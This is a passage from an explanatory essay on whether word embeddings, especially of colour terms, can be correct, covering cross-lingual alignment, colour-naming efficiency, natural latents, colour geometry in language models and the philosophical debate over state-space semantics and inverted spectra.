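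Some mismatches do come from differences between the vocabularies. Vulić and colleagues mention Spanish "dedo", which means both "finger" and "toe", and say that such cases are relatively rare. No rotation can map the single vector for "dedo" onto the vectors for both English words. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) found that the best matrix varies between neighbourhoods of words, so a single matrix for a whole language is only an approximation.

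### Which meanings match best

An average over thousands of words hides differences between areas of vocabulary. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared the neighbourhoods of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best. Words for common actions, artefacts and natural kinds, such as animals and plants, matched much less well.

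Words for relatives match better across languages than words for animals, though someone who thinks that languages copy their categories from nature might have expected the opposite. Thompson and colleagues point out that the best-matched areas have a lot of internal structure. For example, the word for three belongs between the words for two and four in any language with number words, whatever its speakers count. Someone who thinks categories come from nature can reply that a word's neighbours in an embedding reflect how people write about a thing as well as which thing the word picks out. "Dog" could have a translation that applies to exactly the same animals but has different neighbours, if one country's texts are about pets and the other's are about herding. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* gives the example of the rose, which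 suggests romance in some languages but not in others. An embedding learned from text mixes the two, so a poor match doesn't show that the words apply to different things.

In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis et al. (2023) compared 35 languages and found that words within one area of meaning had similar relations to one another across languages, while the relations between areas varied more. Concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones, and both varied with geographical, environmental and cultural distance. The same general pattern appeared in Wikipedia and in 38,500 English essays by learners with these native languages. Since all the essays are in English, differences in vocabulary can't be the only source of the variation.

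### One network for many languages

Today's chatbots learn many languages in a single network, so we can ask whether they store a meaning once or once per language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same parts to represent smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and language-specific parts to produce the answer as "big", "grand" or "大". When the researchers replaced the shared representation of "small" with one for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the sentence.

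So a network can have something like a common vocabulary of concepts underlying the words of different languages. But this is weaker evidence for shared meanings than agreement between separately trained networks would be. When a network has limited room, training favors reusing the same parts for "small" and "petit" even if the two words differ somewhat, and the test sentence required only a rough match.

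### Colour vocabularies

Researchers can check directly which things a colour word applies to by showing people coloured chips and asking them to name the colours. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay compared the main colour words of many languages, leaving out narrow ones like "crimson" and ones that apply only to certain objects, like "blond". They found that each language had between two and eleven main colour words, and proposed that languages add them in a partly fixed order. A language with two words divides light and warm colours from dark and cool ones. The third word is for red. Green and yellow come next, then blue, then brown, and finally purple, pink, orange and grey.

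The World Color Survey collected names for 330 colour chips from speakers of 110 languages, most of them without a written tradition. Many of these languages have one word for both green and blue. Russian, which was not part of the survey, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. The boundaries of "red" vary too. In a language with three colour words, the word for red usually also covers orange and much of yellow.

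This is a problem for anyone who wants one correct embedding for "red" in all languages. In a language with three basic color words, the best translation of English "red" applies to ripe lemons as well as to blood. The pair would pass an alignment test, but a vector that captured the other word's meaning exactly would be wrong for "red".

### Simplicity and precision

The differences between colour vocabularies are far from random. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, explain them as different compromises between two costs. A language with few colour words is simple to use, but leaves the listener unsure which colour the speaker means. A language with many is more precise and more complex. They measure both in bits of information. Complexity is the information that a word carries about what the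 speaker has in mind, and accuracy is the information that it gives the listener about the actual colour. An efficient vocabulary has the lowest possible value of

complexity − β × accuracy,

where the number β says how much a language values accuracy.

Suppose there are eight equally common hues arranged in a circle. Speakers are never quite certain which hue they saw, so they give the one they think they saw a probability of 1/2 and each of its two neighbours 1/4. The table compares five vocabularies.

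| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all hues | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, each for four neighbouring hues | 1 | 0.59 |
| Two words, each for every other hue | 1 | 0 |
| Four words, each for two neighbouring hues | 2 | 1.19 |
| Eight words | 3 | 1.50 |

The two vocabularies with two words are equally complex, but in the second the words alternate from one hue to the next. Any confusion between neighbouring hues switches the word, and the listener learns nothing. No value of β could make this vocabulary a good choice. The best of the five vocabularies depends on β. It has one word when β is 1.5, four when β is 2, and eight when β is 4.

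Languages can also differ in where they put the boundaries between words. There are four equally efficient ways to cut the circle into halves. Real colours are less symmetrical, because some differences between hues are easier to see than others and people need to talk about some colours more often. Both factors favour certain boundaries, and *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that both play a role.

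Zaslavsky and colleagues report that real colour vocabularies are close to the theoretical limit and resemble the efficient artificial ones found by varying only β. As β rises, the artificial vocabularies change abruptly at certain points, which suggests how a language might acquire new colour words. According to *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), this sequence roughly reproduces Berlin and Kay's order. The theory also explains why speakers of one language disagree about borderline shades, since an efficient vocabulary can have gradual boundaries between words. The 2019 paper applies the theory to names for artefacts and animals too, so it may hold beyond colour.

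An efficient vocabulary could arise without anybody planning it. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) had neural networks learn colour names from earlier networks and use the names to communicate. The networks developed efficient vocabularies similar to human ones. Neither learning alone nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

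Both sides can use these findings. Someone who doubts that "red" has a correct meaning can point out that languages with different values of β draw different boundaries, and all of them are efficient. The other side can reply that almost every conceivable vocabulary is inefficient, and that a language with a given β has few efficient options. But efficiency depends on which colours look alike to people and how often people need to talk about each one. A species with different eyes would have a different set of efficient vocabularies, so the constraint comes from human vision and needs as well as from light.

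### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell give a more general argument for shared concepts, which doesn't depend on human senses. They start from the observation that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Babies could hardly do this if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, so they must do most of the narrowing before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell ask which concepts different minds could be sure to share.

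They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it differently. Each uses latent variables, quantities that an agent doesn't observe directly but infers in order to explain its observations. Suppose both look at two small patches of a picture of a bike, which may be red or blue, and Alice's latent variable is the bike's colour. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

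- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows the colour, one patch tells her nothing more about the other. Everything that the patches have in common goes through the colour.
- **Redundancy.** Either patch alone is enough to work out the colour.

Another example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. A thermometer in any part of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and given the temperature, the exact movements of molecules in two distant parts are nearly independent.

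According to the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from any latent Bob uses, provided that his also meets the mediation condition. This is because Bob's latent must carry all the information that the patches share, and redundancy means that the colour is part of that information. Bob might think in terms of "red racing bike" and "blue touring bike", but these concepts still include the colour. The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Alice can't recover the type of bike from the colour. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and their concepts match one to one.

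Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among latents that meet the mediation condition, only a natural one has this guarantee. Bob could use either the left patch or the right patch itself as his latent, because knowing one patch completely makes the two independent. For Alice to translate in both cases, her latent has to be readable from each patch separately, which is the redundancy condition.

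The theorem gives a believer in correct embeddings a reason to think that a concept like temperature or the colour of an object could belong to the world more than to any one mind. It answers a worry that Wentworth and Lorell take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can make identical predictions and have nothing in common internally. However, the theorem fixes only the content, not the vehicle, so it doesn't support any particular numbers or angles between vectors.

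Natural latents don't always exist. If a shadow falls across both patches, they share something besides the colour, so mediation fails. If one patch shows only the black tyre, redundancy fails. Suppose the bike is a shade between red and orange, each patch is equally likely to look red or orange, and the two patches look the same in 80% of pictures. Then no latent meets both conditions exactly. If Alice uses the look of the left patch as her latent, the right patch leaves her with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem allows for approximate cases, but the error it permits is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 1.44 bits here. That guarantees nothing, because a choice between red and orange contains only one bit.

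The agents also have to make the same predictions and divide up what they observe in the same way. Two people looking at the same picture may meet this condition, but a person who sees bikes and a network that only reads about them observe different things, unless the theorem is applied to the text alone. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for how the parts of an observation are related. They offer this as an intuition, without a proof. They also cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks converge in practice, but Gröger and colleagues dispute this for the distances between representations.

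Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which shades the word "red" covers. The latent in the bike example is the colour of one bike, which can be any of a great many shades. Two people can agree on the exact shade and still disagree about whether to call it red or orange, as speakers of English and speakers of a language with three colour words routinely would.

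## How closely do embeddings of colour words match colour as people see it?

Colour is a good test of whether an embedding can be correct, because researchers have measured how similar colours look to people. They show people pairs of coloured patches and ask how different the two colours look, which gives a table of similarities that doesn't come from text. An embedding that puts red nearer to blue than to orange therefore conflicts with evidence from outside the network. Researchers can show the same patches to speakers of different languages, even though languages draw the line between "red" and "orange" in different places.

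These tests compare embeddings with human colour vision, not with the physics of light. Ordered by wavelength, colours form a line from red to violet. But people see red and violet as fairly similar, and purples, which no single wavelength produces, join the ends of the line into a circle. A network that learns from text could follow either order, or neither.

### Coordinates for colour

Most studies compare embeddings with CIELAB, a coordinate system published by the International Commission on Illumination in 1976. It describes each colour by its lightness (L\*) and its position between green and red (a\*) and between blue and yellow (b\*). On a computer screen, pure red is at about (53, 80, 67), orange at (75, 24, 79) and blue at (32, 79, −108). The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between their points. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual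 Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gives about 2.3 units as the smallest difference people can notice under controlled conditions.

CIELAB is based on measurements of which colours people can tell apart. Its axes are a convention, and there are several alternatives, such as the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB) that a screen uses. Its formula was designed to give a just noticeable step about the same length everywhere. This only partly succeeded, and a later formula, CIEDE2000, corrects the distances. So an embedding can be accurate about colour without reproducing CIELAB's three numbers, and even CIELAB's distances only approximate human judgement.

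A colour word also covers many shades, whereas a point in CIELAB is a single shade. To place "red" in CIELAB, researchers have to choose one shade to stand for it or collect many shades that people have called red.

The toy network shows how such a comparison works. The last two columns divide each distance by the largest in its set.

| Pair | Toy network | CIELAB | Toy network, scaled | CIELAB, scaled |
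|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1.0 | 61 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Red and blue | 3.6 | 176 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Orange and blue | 3.2 | 200 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Red and orange are the closest pair in both the toy network and CIELAB, but the furthest pair is red and blue in the network and orange and blue in CIELAB. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs by distance, is 0.5. It would be 1 if the two orders were the same and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

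### Results before 2025

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) reported an early test of language models trained only on text. They compared the distances between the models' vectors for single-word colour terms with the distances between colour chips in CIELAB coordinates, and also fitted a linear map from the vectors to the coordinates. The match was significant by both methods, and on average it was better for warm colours than for cool ones. The linear map is the more lenient test because it needn't preserve the angles between the vectors.

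*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a model could apply its knowledge of colour words to colours given as numbers. The study used 367 colours, and its prompts paired RGB codes with names, for example (255, 0, 0) with "red". In one test, the prompt contained the primary and secondary colours and various shades of red, and the model had to name other colours, such as navy blue.

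GPT-3 might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space. "Red" then had a false code, but its relations to the other colours stayed the same. In another version, they assigned the names to the codes at random, which destroyed the relations too. GPT-3 named 23% of colours correctly with the true codes, 21% with rotated codes and 11% with random ones. Four smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, never named more than 11% correctly.

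The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". GPT-3 could therefore have scored points by repeating the name of the closest code in the prompt, which works with rotated codes but not with random ones. Patel and Pavlick report lower scores but the same trends when they required the exact name, so repetition probably isn't the whole explanation. Rotated codes worked almost as well as true ones, as one would expect if the model had learned how colours are related but not where each one lies.

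Huh and colleagues used colour as evidence that networks approach a model of the world. They made one layout of colours by counting which pixel colours occur close together in photographs, and others from language models trained on text. All of them roughly resembled the layout in CIELAB. In photographs, similar colours occur together more often than chance would predict, and so have a high PMI, because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface. But cameras record red, green and blue light because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. The agreement between pixels and text may therefore reflect the human eye, which influenced both.

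In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models directly to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and timbres. The ratings correlated with human ones in all six areas, and the colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. Marjieh and colleagues regard these correlations as a lower limit on how much can be learned about perception from language. The models received each colour as a hex code, such as #FF0000 for pure red, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in two digits each. A model could therefore work out some similarities from the digits without knowing anything about colour words.

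### A loop of hues

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) put each colour name into a sentence about an object of that colour and used an OpenAI text-embedding model to turn the sentence into a vector of 3,072 numbers. In the three dimensions with the most variation, the colours formed a bent loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. An embedding that followed wavelength would have formed an open line.

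The loop covers only part of human colour vision. Modell and colleagues removed greyish colours, very bright ones and names that didn't obviously refer to a colour. The remaining colours differed mainly in hue, so we can learn little from the result about whether the model also arranges colours by lightness or vividness.

Colours can be in the right order along a loop without being the right distances apart, and Modell and colleagues worked out when a curve like this would have both properties. Suppose the cosine between the vectors for two nearby colours is 1 − a × d², where d is their difference in hue and a is a fixed number. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so these are √(2a) × d apart. A path along the loop consists of many such short steps, so its length is √(2a) times the total change in hue, however much the loop bends. A network could therefore represent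 hue distances accurately along the loop even if the cosine between far-apart colours, such as red and green, didn't reflect their difference in hue.

For the dates of the year, which also formed a loop, path lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For colours, Modell and colleagues call equal spacing only "weakly plausible". In a related test on the small model GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but recent years were spaced further apart. All of this required reducing the text-embedding vectors to a few dimensions, and the dimensions left out often had clear structure too. The full vectors therefore encode more about colour words than their hue, and an ordinary cosine combines all of that information.

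### Colour inside newer language models

Two studies from 2026 tracked how language models represent colour across their layers. Both used small models with published weights, because outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of the largest commercial ones.

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave four models short prompts containing hex codes. They took the hidden state of the last token at every layer and compared the cosines between these states with human similarity judgements. They also drew a two-dimensional map of the colours for each layer. The first layers showed only fragments of structure. A colour wheel then appeared in the early-middle layers and weakened towards the output. In one model, Qwen-3-4B, the match with human judgements recovered briefly in later layers, then declined again.

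A model may use this structure when it names a colour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes experiments that moved hidden states gradually along curved structures of this kind. When the task was to name the colour of a hex code, the model's answers changed smoothly as the hidden state moved, so the curve affects the model's behaviour. However, this isn't evidence about the embedding of "red", since a model has to work out a hex code's colour from its digits.

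Loyola and colleagues used people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", in up to ten languages. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each description and compared the resulting vectors with the colours' CIELAB coordinates. They scored the match with a version of CKA in which similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as distance grows. They calculated a similar score between languages, using descriptions of the same colours. The table shows the five text-only models, with CIELAB scores from samples of 122 English descriptions.

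| Model | CIELAB, best layer | CIELAB, last layer | Between languages, input rows | Between languages, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a colour geometry that languages partly share. In their view, this geometry comes from how people use colour words and only weakly reflects how colours look. They attribute the low scores near the output to the training objective, which rewards predicting the next word. The words that follow "dark red" may have little to do with how similar red looks to orange.

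But the two kinds of score aren't comparable, because CKA is higher by chance when vectors are long and inputs are few, as Gröger and colleagues pointed out. For pure noise and 122 inputs, ordinary CKA would be about 0.97 between two sets of vectors of length 3,584, but about 0.15 between one such set and the three CIELAB coordinates. Chance levels are lower for real hidden states, but chance still raises the scores between languages more. Recomputing each score with the colours shuffled would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

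Repeated words may explain part of the match with CIELAB, as they may explain the agreement between Usama and Chang's untrained models. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the input rows matched CIELAB better than any later layer. The averages for "dark green" and "light green" both include the row for "green", so they would be close even if every row were random. Descriptions with a basic colour term like "green" or "red" matched CIELAB much better (0.31 to 0.41 at the best layer) than descriptions without one (0.07 to 0.10). Loyola and colleagues take this to mean that basic terms call up the structure of colour perception, but it could also be because these terms recur more often. A network with random input rows would be a good control.

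The models can encode information about colour despite the weak match. Loyola and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states, and one distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy in layer 6 of Mistral-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. There is little evidence for their argument that accuracy is highest where the match with CIELAB is best. Only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were significant, and in the samples of 122 descriptions, Mistral matched CIELAB best at the input rows.

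### Matching colours without their names

A harder test than correlation is to remove the names and try to recover them from the distances alone, much as vec2vec matched passages without known pairs. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment does this by searching for the pairing of items that makes the two sets of distances as similar as possible. The pairing is probabilistic, so one item can partly match several others.

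In the toy network, the squared differences between the scaled distances add up to about 0.03 when we pair each word with its own colour, and to about 0.001 when we swap red and orange. The method would therefore match only blue correctly, despite the positive rank correlation.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues applied the method to people in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025). Participants saw pairs drawn from 93 colours and rated how different the two colours looked; 426 had typical colour vision and 257 had red-green colour blindness. According to the abstract of an earlier version, the method correctly matched typical participants' colours with one another from these ratings alone, but could not match colour-blind participants' colours with those of typical participants. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* objects to the stronger claim that people therefore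 have the same experience of colour.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used the same data to compare people with language models. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of every pair of the 93 colours from their hex codes, then compared the average ratings with those of typical participants.

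| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB (CIEDE2000 distances) | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Random pairing would get about one colour right. GPT-4 got 85 right and CIELAB got 4, even though their rank correlations are close, so GPT-4 probably did not simply calculate its ratings from a standard colour formula.

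CIELAB's poor result also affects how we should read Loyola and colleagues' scores, because a network could match human judgements well and CIELAB badly. The mismatch between CIELAB and human judgements may partly come from their scales. CIELAB is designed so that equal small distances look equally different, and its distances keep growing for very different colours. A person rating differences from 0 to 7 may give the maximum to both the red-blue pair and the orange-blue pair. This difference in scale has little effect on rank correlation, but it does affect the matching method, which compares the sizes of the distances.

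The result for GPT-4, an older model, concerns only its answers. Kawakita and colleagues could not examine its embeddings, so they leave open whether its internal representation of colour is similar to people's. GPT-4 may also have learned from images as well as text. Both the participants and most of the training text probably came from English-speaking cultures, which could have increased the agreement.

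Vision networks allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can inspect their vectors. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that compared sixteen networks with human colour judgements, using correlation and matching colours without their names. CLIP came closest to the fine structure of the human judgements. The captions in its training data may have helped by showing which colours people group under one name, but CLIP's design and training images may also differ from those of the other networks.

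### What text leaves out

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour from language. Many of them associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) measured where colour words lie in word embeddings along directions such as the one from "cold" to "hot", and found that these positions predicted how both blind and sighted people rated the colours. Text therefore contains these associations, and someone who has never seen red could learn them from conversation. But a person can know that red is "hot" without knowing how similar two shades of red look.

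Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) compared how painters, colour-blind adults, adults with typical colour vision, and ChatGPT understood colour metaphors. Colour-blind adults and those with typical vision gave similar answers, while painters did better on unfamiliar metaphors. ChatGPT's explanations relied on emotional and cultural associations and rarely mentioned physical experience. Working with colours may therefore teach people something that text conveys poorly, though the painters may simply have thought more about colour.

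Colour words are also much coarser than colour vision. People can distinguish two reds that are a few CIELAB units apart, but writers would call both of them "red". Ordinary text would then not determine how far apart a network places the two shades.

If "correct" means accurate about human colour vision, an embedding of "red" can be right or wrong about some relations. Red should come between orange and purple in the order of hues, and be nearer to both than to green. Modell and colleagues' loop meets the first condition. Different coordinates can be equally accurate, though, because rotating a colour space doesn't change these relations. There is also no agreed scale yet, because CIELAB, people's ratings and the networks all space the colours differently.

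Even the relations between colours depend on who is seeing them. People with red-green colour blindness speak the same language and write some of the same text as people with typical colour vision, but GPT-4's ratings matched theirs on only one colour out of 93, no better than chance. No single arrangement of colours can be accurate for both groups, so an embedding of "red" can't be right for everyone.

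## Can the relations among vectors fix what they mean?

An embedding of "red" can be right or wrong about red only if it represents red. Nothing about two numbers such as (2, 0) connects them with a colour. According to the structural view, the connection comes from the vector's relations to other vectors. On this view, if a vector is close to the one for orange and far from the one for green, and the vectors for all other words are in their places too, it could hardly mean anything but red.

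The view has a good deal in its favour. The numbers for "red" change with every seed, so its meaning can't depend on them, but separately trained networks agree to some extent on which words are neighbours. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list three psychological findings that the view would explain: people largely agree about which things are similar, they recognise a word faster after a related one, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others. Fleming and Shea (2024) describe a current version of the view for conscious experience, in which two experiences seem alike because the patterns of brain activity behind them are close together.

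### State-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed the structural view for brains and neural networks in the 1980s. If a network has three hidden units, each of its hidden states is a point in a three-dimensional space. Churchland proposed that the closer two concepts' points are, the more similar their meanings. One of his examples is a space of faces, in which similar-looking faces lie near each other.

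The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore called this "state-space semantics" and attacked it in their book *Holism* (1992). They argued that positions can be compared within one space, but that no two people or networks have the same space. One network may have three hidden units and another ten, or the two may detect colours with different sensors. To call the spaces the same, we would have to say that their dimensions have the same meaning, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was meant to explain. If every meaning also depends on all the others, a difference in one meaning between two people would make all their meanings differ, and communication would be impossible.

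Laakso, a philosopher, and Cottrell, a computer scientist, replied with a measurement. For m colour samples, they computed the m(m − 1)/2 distances between pairs of hidden states within each of two networks, then correlated the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units, and nobody has to say what any unit stands for. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) later proposed a similar comparison for neuroscience, where it is hard to pair each unit of a model with a recording site in the brain.

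Laakso and Cottrell's networks sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received measurements of each sample's light at twelve wavelengths, encoded as decimals, binary digits or bumps of activity over groups of five units. Others received only the sample's number in the list, written as three digits. These numbers were still informative, because the list was in order of colour, with all the reds first. Laakso and Cottrell compare networks with different kinds of input to species with different senses. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units.

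| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same kind of input, different seeds, three hidden units | above 0.87 |
| Light measurements in different forms, three hidden units | above 0.8 |
| Light measurements, three to ten hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| List numbers, three to ten hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Light measurements against list numbers, second experiment | about 0.3 |

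In the second experiment, the distances between hidden states correlated with the distances between inputs at only 0.23 for light measurements and 0.33 for list numbers, and the hidden states were therefore not copies of the inputs. So Laakso and Cottrell did answer the objection about dimensions. A network with three hidden units and one with ten can have nearly the same pattern of distances, and we can check this without interpreting either network.

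The high correlations are weaker evidence that the networks independently learned the same structure, because all of them were trained with the same five labels. Suppose two networks each group the colours into five tight clusters, one per label, but the distances between clusters in one network are unrelated to those in the other. In both, these distances average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. About a fifth of all pairs of colours lie within a cluster, at a distance near 0 in both networks. Those pairs raise the correlation to about 0.83, even though the networks share only the grouping of colours by label.

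The last row of the table also limits the conclusion. Networks given the same kind of input agreed closely with one another but hardly agreed with networks given the other kind. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the most likely cause of this low agreement between the groups. If so, their "species" of network come to agree only once they have learned the common labels thoroughly.

### What Fodor and Lepore's objection retains

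Churchland regarded these results as a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that he had answered a different question. Each dimension of a network's hidden states corresponds to a unit, or to a neuron in a brain, whereas they had asked about dimensions that are properties a person ascribes to things, such as hardness or weight. In their view, a way to compare brains with different numbers of neurons need not tell us when two people with different beliefs share a concept.

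Fodor and Lepore imagine one person who places things by hardness, colour and weight, and another who also places them by how animate they are and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Both agree about the hardness, colour and weight of rocks, but Fodor and Lepore argue that this doesn't settle whether the two people have similar concepts of a rock. In another example, two people have the same beliefs about Nebraska, except that one also thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, a city the other has never heard of.

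A defender of the structural view can answer that distances reflect such differences. In the calculation below, each person has concepts of a rock, a brick and a turtle, scored from 0 to 1 on hardness, darkness and weight. Rock is (1, 1, 1), brick is (1, 1, 0.5) and turtle is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The second person also scores animacy, with 1 for rocks, 0 for bricks and 0.8 for turtles.

| Pair | First person | Second person |
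|---|---|---|
| Rock and brick | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Rock and turtle | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Brick and turtle | 0.71 | 1.07 |

Rocks are nearest to bricks for the first person and to turtles for the second, and the correlation between the two columns is about −0.9. Laakso and Cottrell's measure therefore detects the disagreement and quantifies it.

But this answer makes the problem worse in another way, because it implies that the two people don't disagree about rocks. They can disagree about rocks only if both mean rocks by "rock", and if every difference of opinion counts as a difference of meaning, they are talking about different things. Similarly, if a network puts red nearer to blue than to orange, we want to say that it is wrong about red. On a purely structural view, it might instead be right about something else that has those relations.

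Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives a dimension its meaning. Churchland could say that a dimension stands for redness because red things cause high values on it. They accept this but ask why the same shouldn't hold for every other concept. If red things can directly give a dimension its meaning, then dogs can do the same for the concept of a dog, and its position among other concepts is no longer what makes it mean dog. A structural theorist who rejects dimensions and relies only on distances faces the same question. Laakso and Cottrell assume that each point is labelled with the stimulus that produced it. Their comparison starts from the knowledge of which colour sample produced each hidden state, so it depends on a causal link before anyone measures a distance.

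They also argue that similar meanings can't replace identical ones. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, so if "is dead" had only a meaning similar to its usual one, "Nixon is dead" could be true while Nixon was still alive. Likewise, an embedding of "red" with nearly the right relations might belong to a word with slightly different boundaries, and a sentence about a reddish-orange car could be true with one word and false with the other. Defenders can reply that people's colour words have blurred boundaries too, so even two English speakers may fail a standard that demands identical meanings.

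### Numbers and colour experience

The structural view has its best precedent in mathematics. In 1965 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf considered two ways of building the numbers out of sets, both starting with the empty set ∅ as 0. In one, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}. In the other, each number is the set that contains only the number before it, so 3 is {{{∅}}}. Arithmetic works equally well with both. But the first set has three members and the second has one, so they can't both be the number 3, and nothing in arithmetic favours either. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not particular objects and that "any object can play the role of 3" (quoted in Rapaport 2022, *A Role for Qualia*).

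By the same reasoning, neither (2, 0) nor (0, 2) is the embedding of "red", and any vector can represent the word if the other vectors are related to it in the right way. Someone who believes in correct embeddings can therefore accept that the numbers are arbitrary and say that an embedding is correct if it has the right system of relations, just as either construction gives correct arithmetic. But the comparison is limited, because there is nothing more to being 3 than coming after 2 and before 4, whereas red seems to be something besides the neighbour of orange.

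Rapaport takes up this difference for colour experience. Philosophers call the felt quality of an experience, such as how red looks to someone, a quale (plural "qualia"). In the inverted spectrum thought experiment, two people both call the top traffic light red and compare it to a fire engine, but the first has the experience that the second has when looking at grass. They agree in everything they say and do, so the same description of the roles their experiences play fits both. Rapaport separates the role from what fills it, and compares the case to two number sequences with the same rule and different starting points. Repeatedly adding 1 gives 0, 1, 2 from 0 and 100, 101, 102 from 100. The rule corresponds to the role and the starting value to the quale, which the physical workings of the brain supply in people. He admits that this doesn't explain why there is any experience, and that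 he wants to know what red is beyond its role, though he is content not to know this about the number 3.

Others think that nothing is left over once the relations are fixed. *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia* (Liu, 2024) compares qualia to coordinates in physics. In general relativity, one can relabel the points of space and time in any smooth way without affecting the equations. In one description a galaxy passes through the point labelled E, and in another it misses E. This troubled Einstein at first, because the laws seemed unable to determine which would happen. The usual answer today is that both descriptions are of the same universe, since no observation could distinguish them and the labels were never part of it. Liu argues that colour experiences are likewise nothing beyond their place in the geometry of colour and their function. An inverted spectrum would then be the same experience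 described with other labels.

Liu grants that this last step is an interpretation and doesn't strictly follow from the lack of observable differences. Someone who thinks that experience is more than structure would answer that the two cases start from different evidence. Physicists introduced the label E themselves and can drop it without losing anything they had observed. But the look of red is one of the things we wanted to explain, so a theory without it leaves out some of the evidence. Rapaport is on this side, and doubts that any argument will get people to switch.

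The meaning of the word "red" may depend little on this dispute. Two people whose experiences of colour are inverted relative to each other would both call fire engines and blood "red", and the same dictionary entry would serve for both. If the word's meaning is the colour of those things, then both people mean red by it, whatever they experience.

### Counting the relabellings

A spectrum can be inverted without anyone noticing only if it has a symmetry that lets colours swap places without changing the distances between them. For example, if red, yellow, green and blue are at the corners of a square, in that order, there are 24 ways to attach the four names to the corners. Eight of these, the original, three rotations and four reflections, keep every distance between colours the same. If someone gave us the four points without names, and the correct distances between the colours, we could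 work out that red is opposite green, but not which corner is red.

| Points for red, yellow, green and blue | Labellings that keep every distance |
|---|---|
| Square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 8 |
| Rectangle: (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) | 4 |
| Irregular: (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1.5) | 1 |

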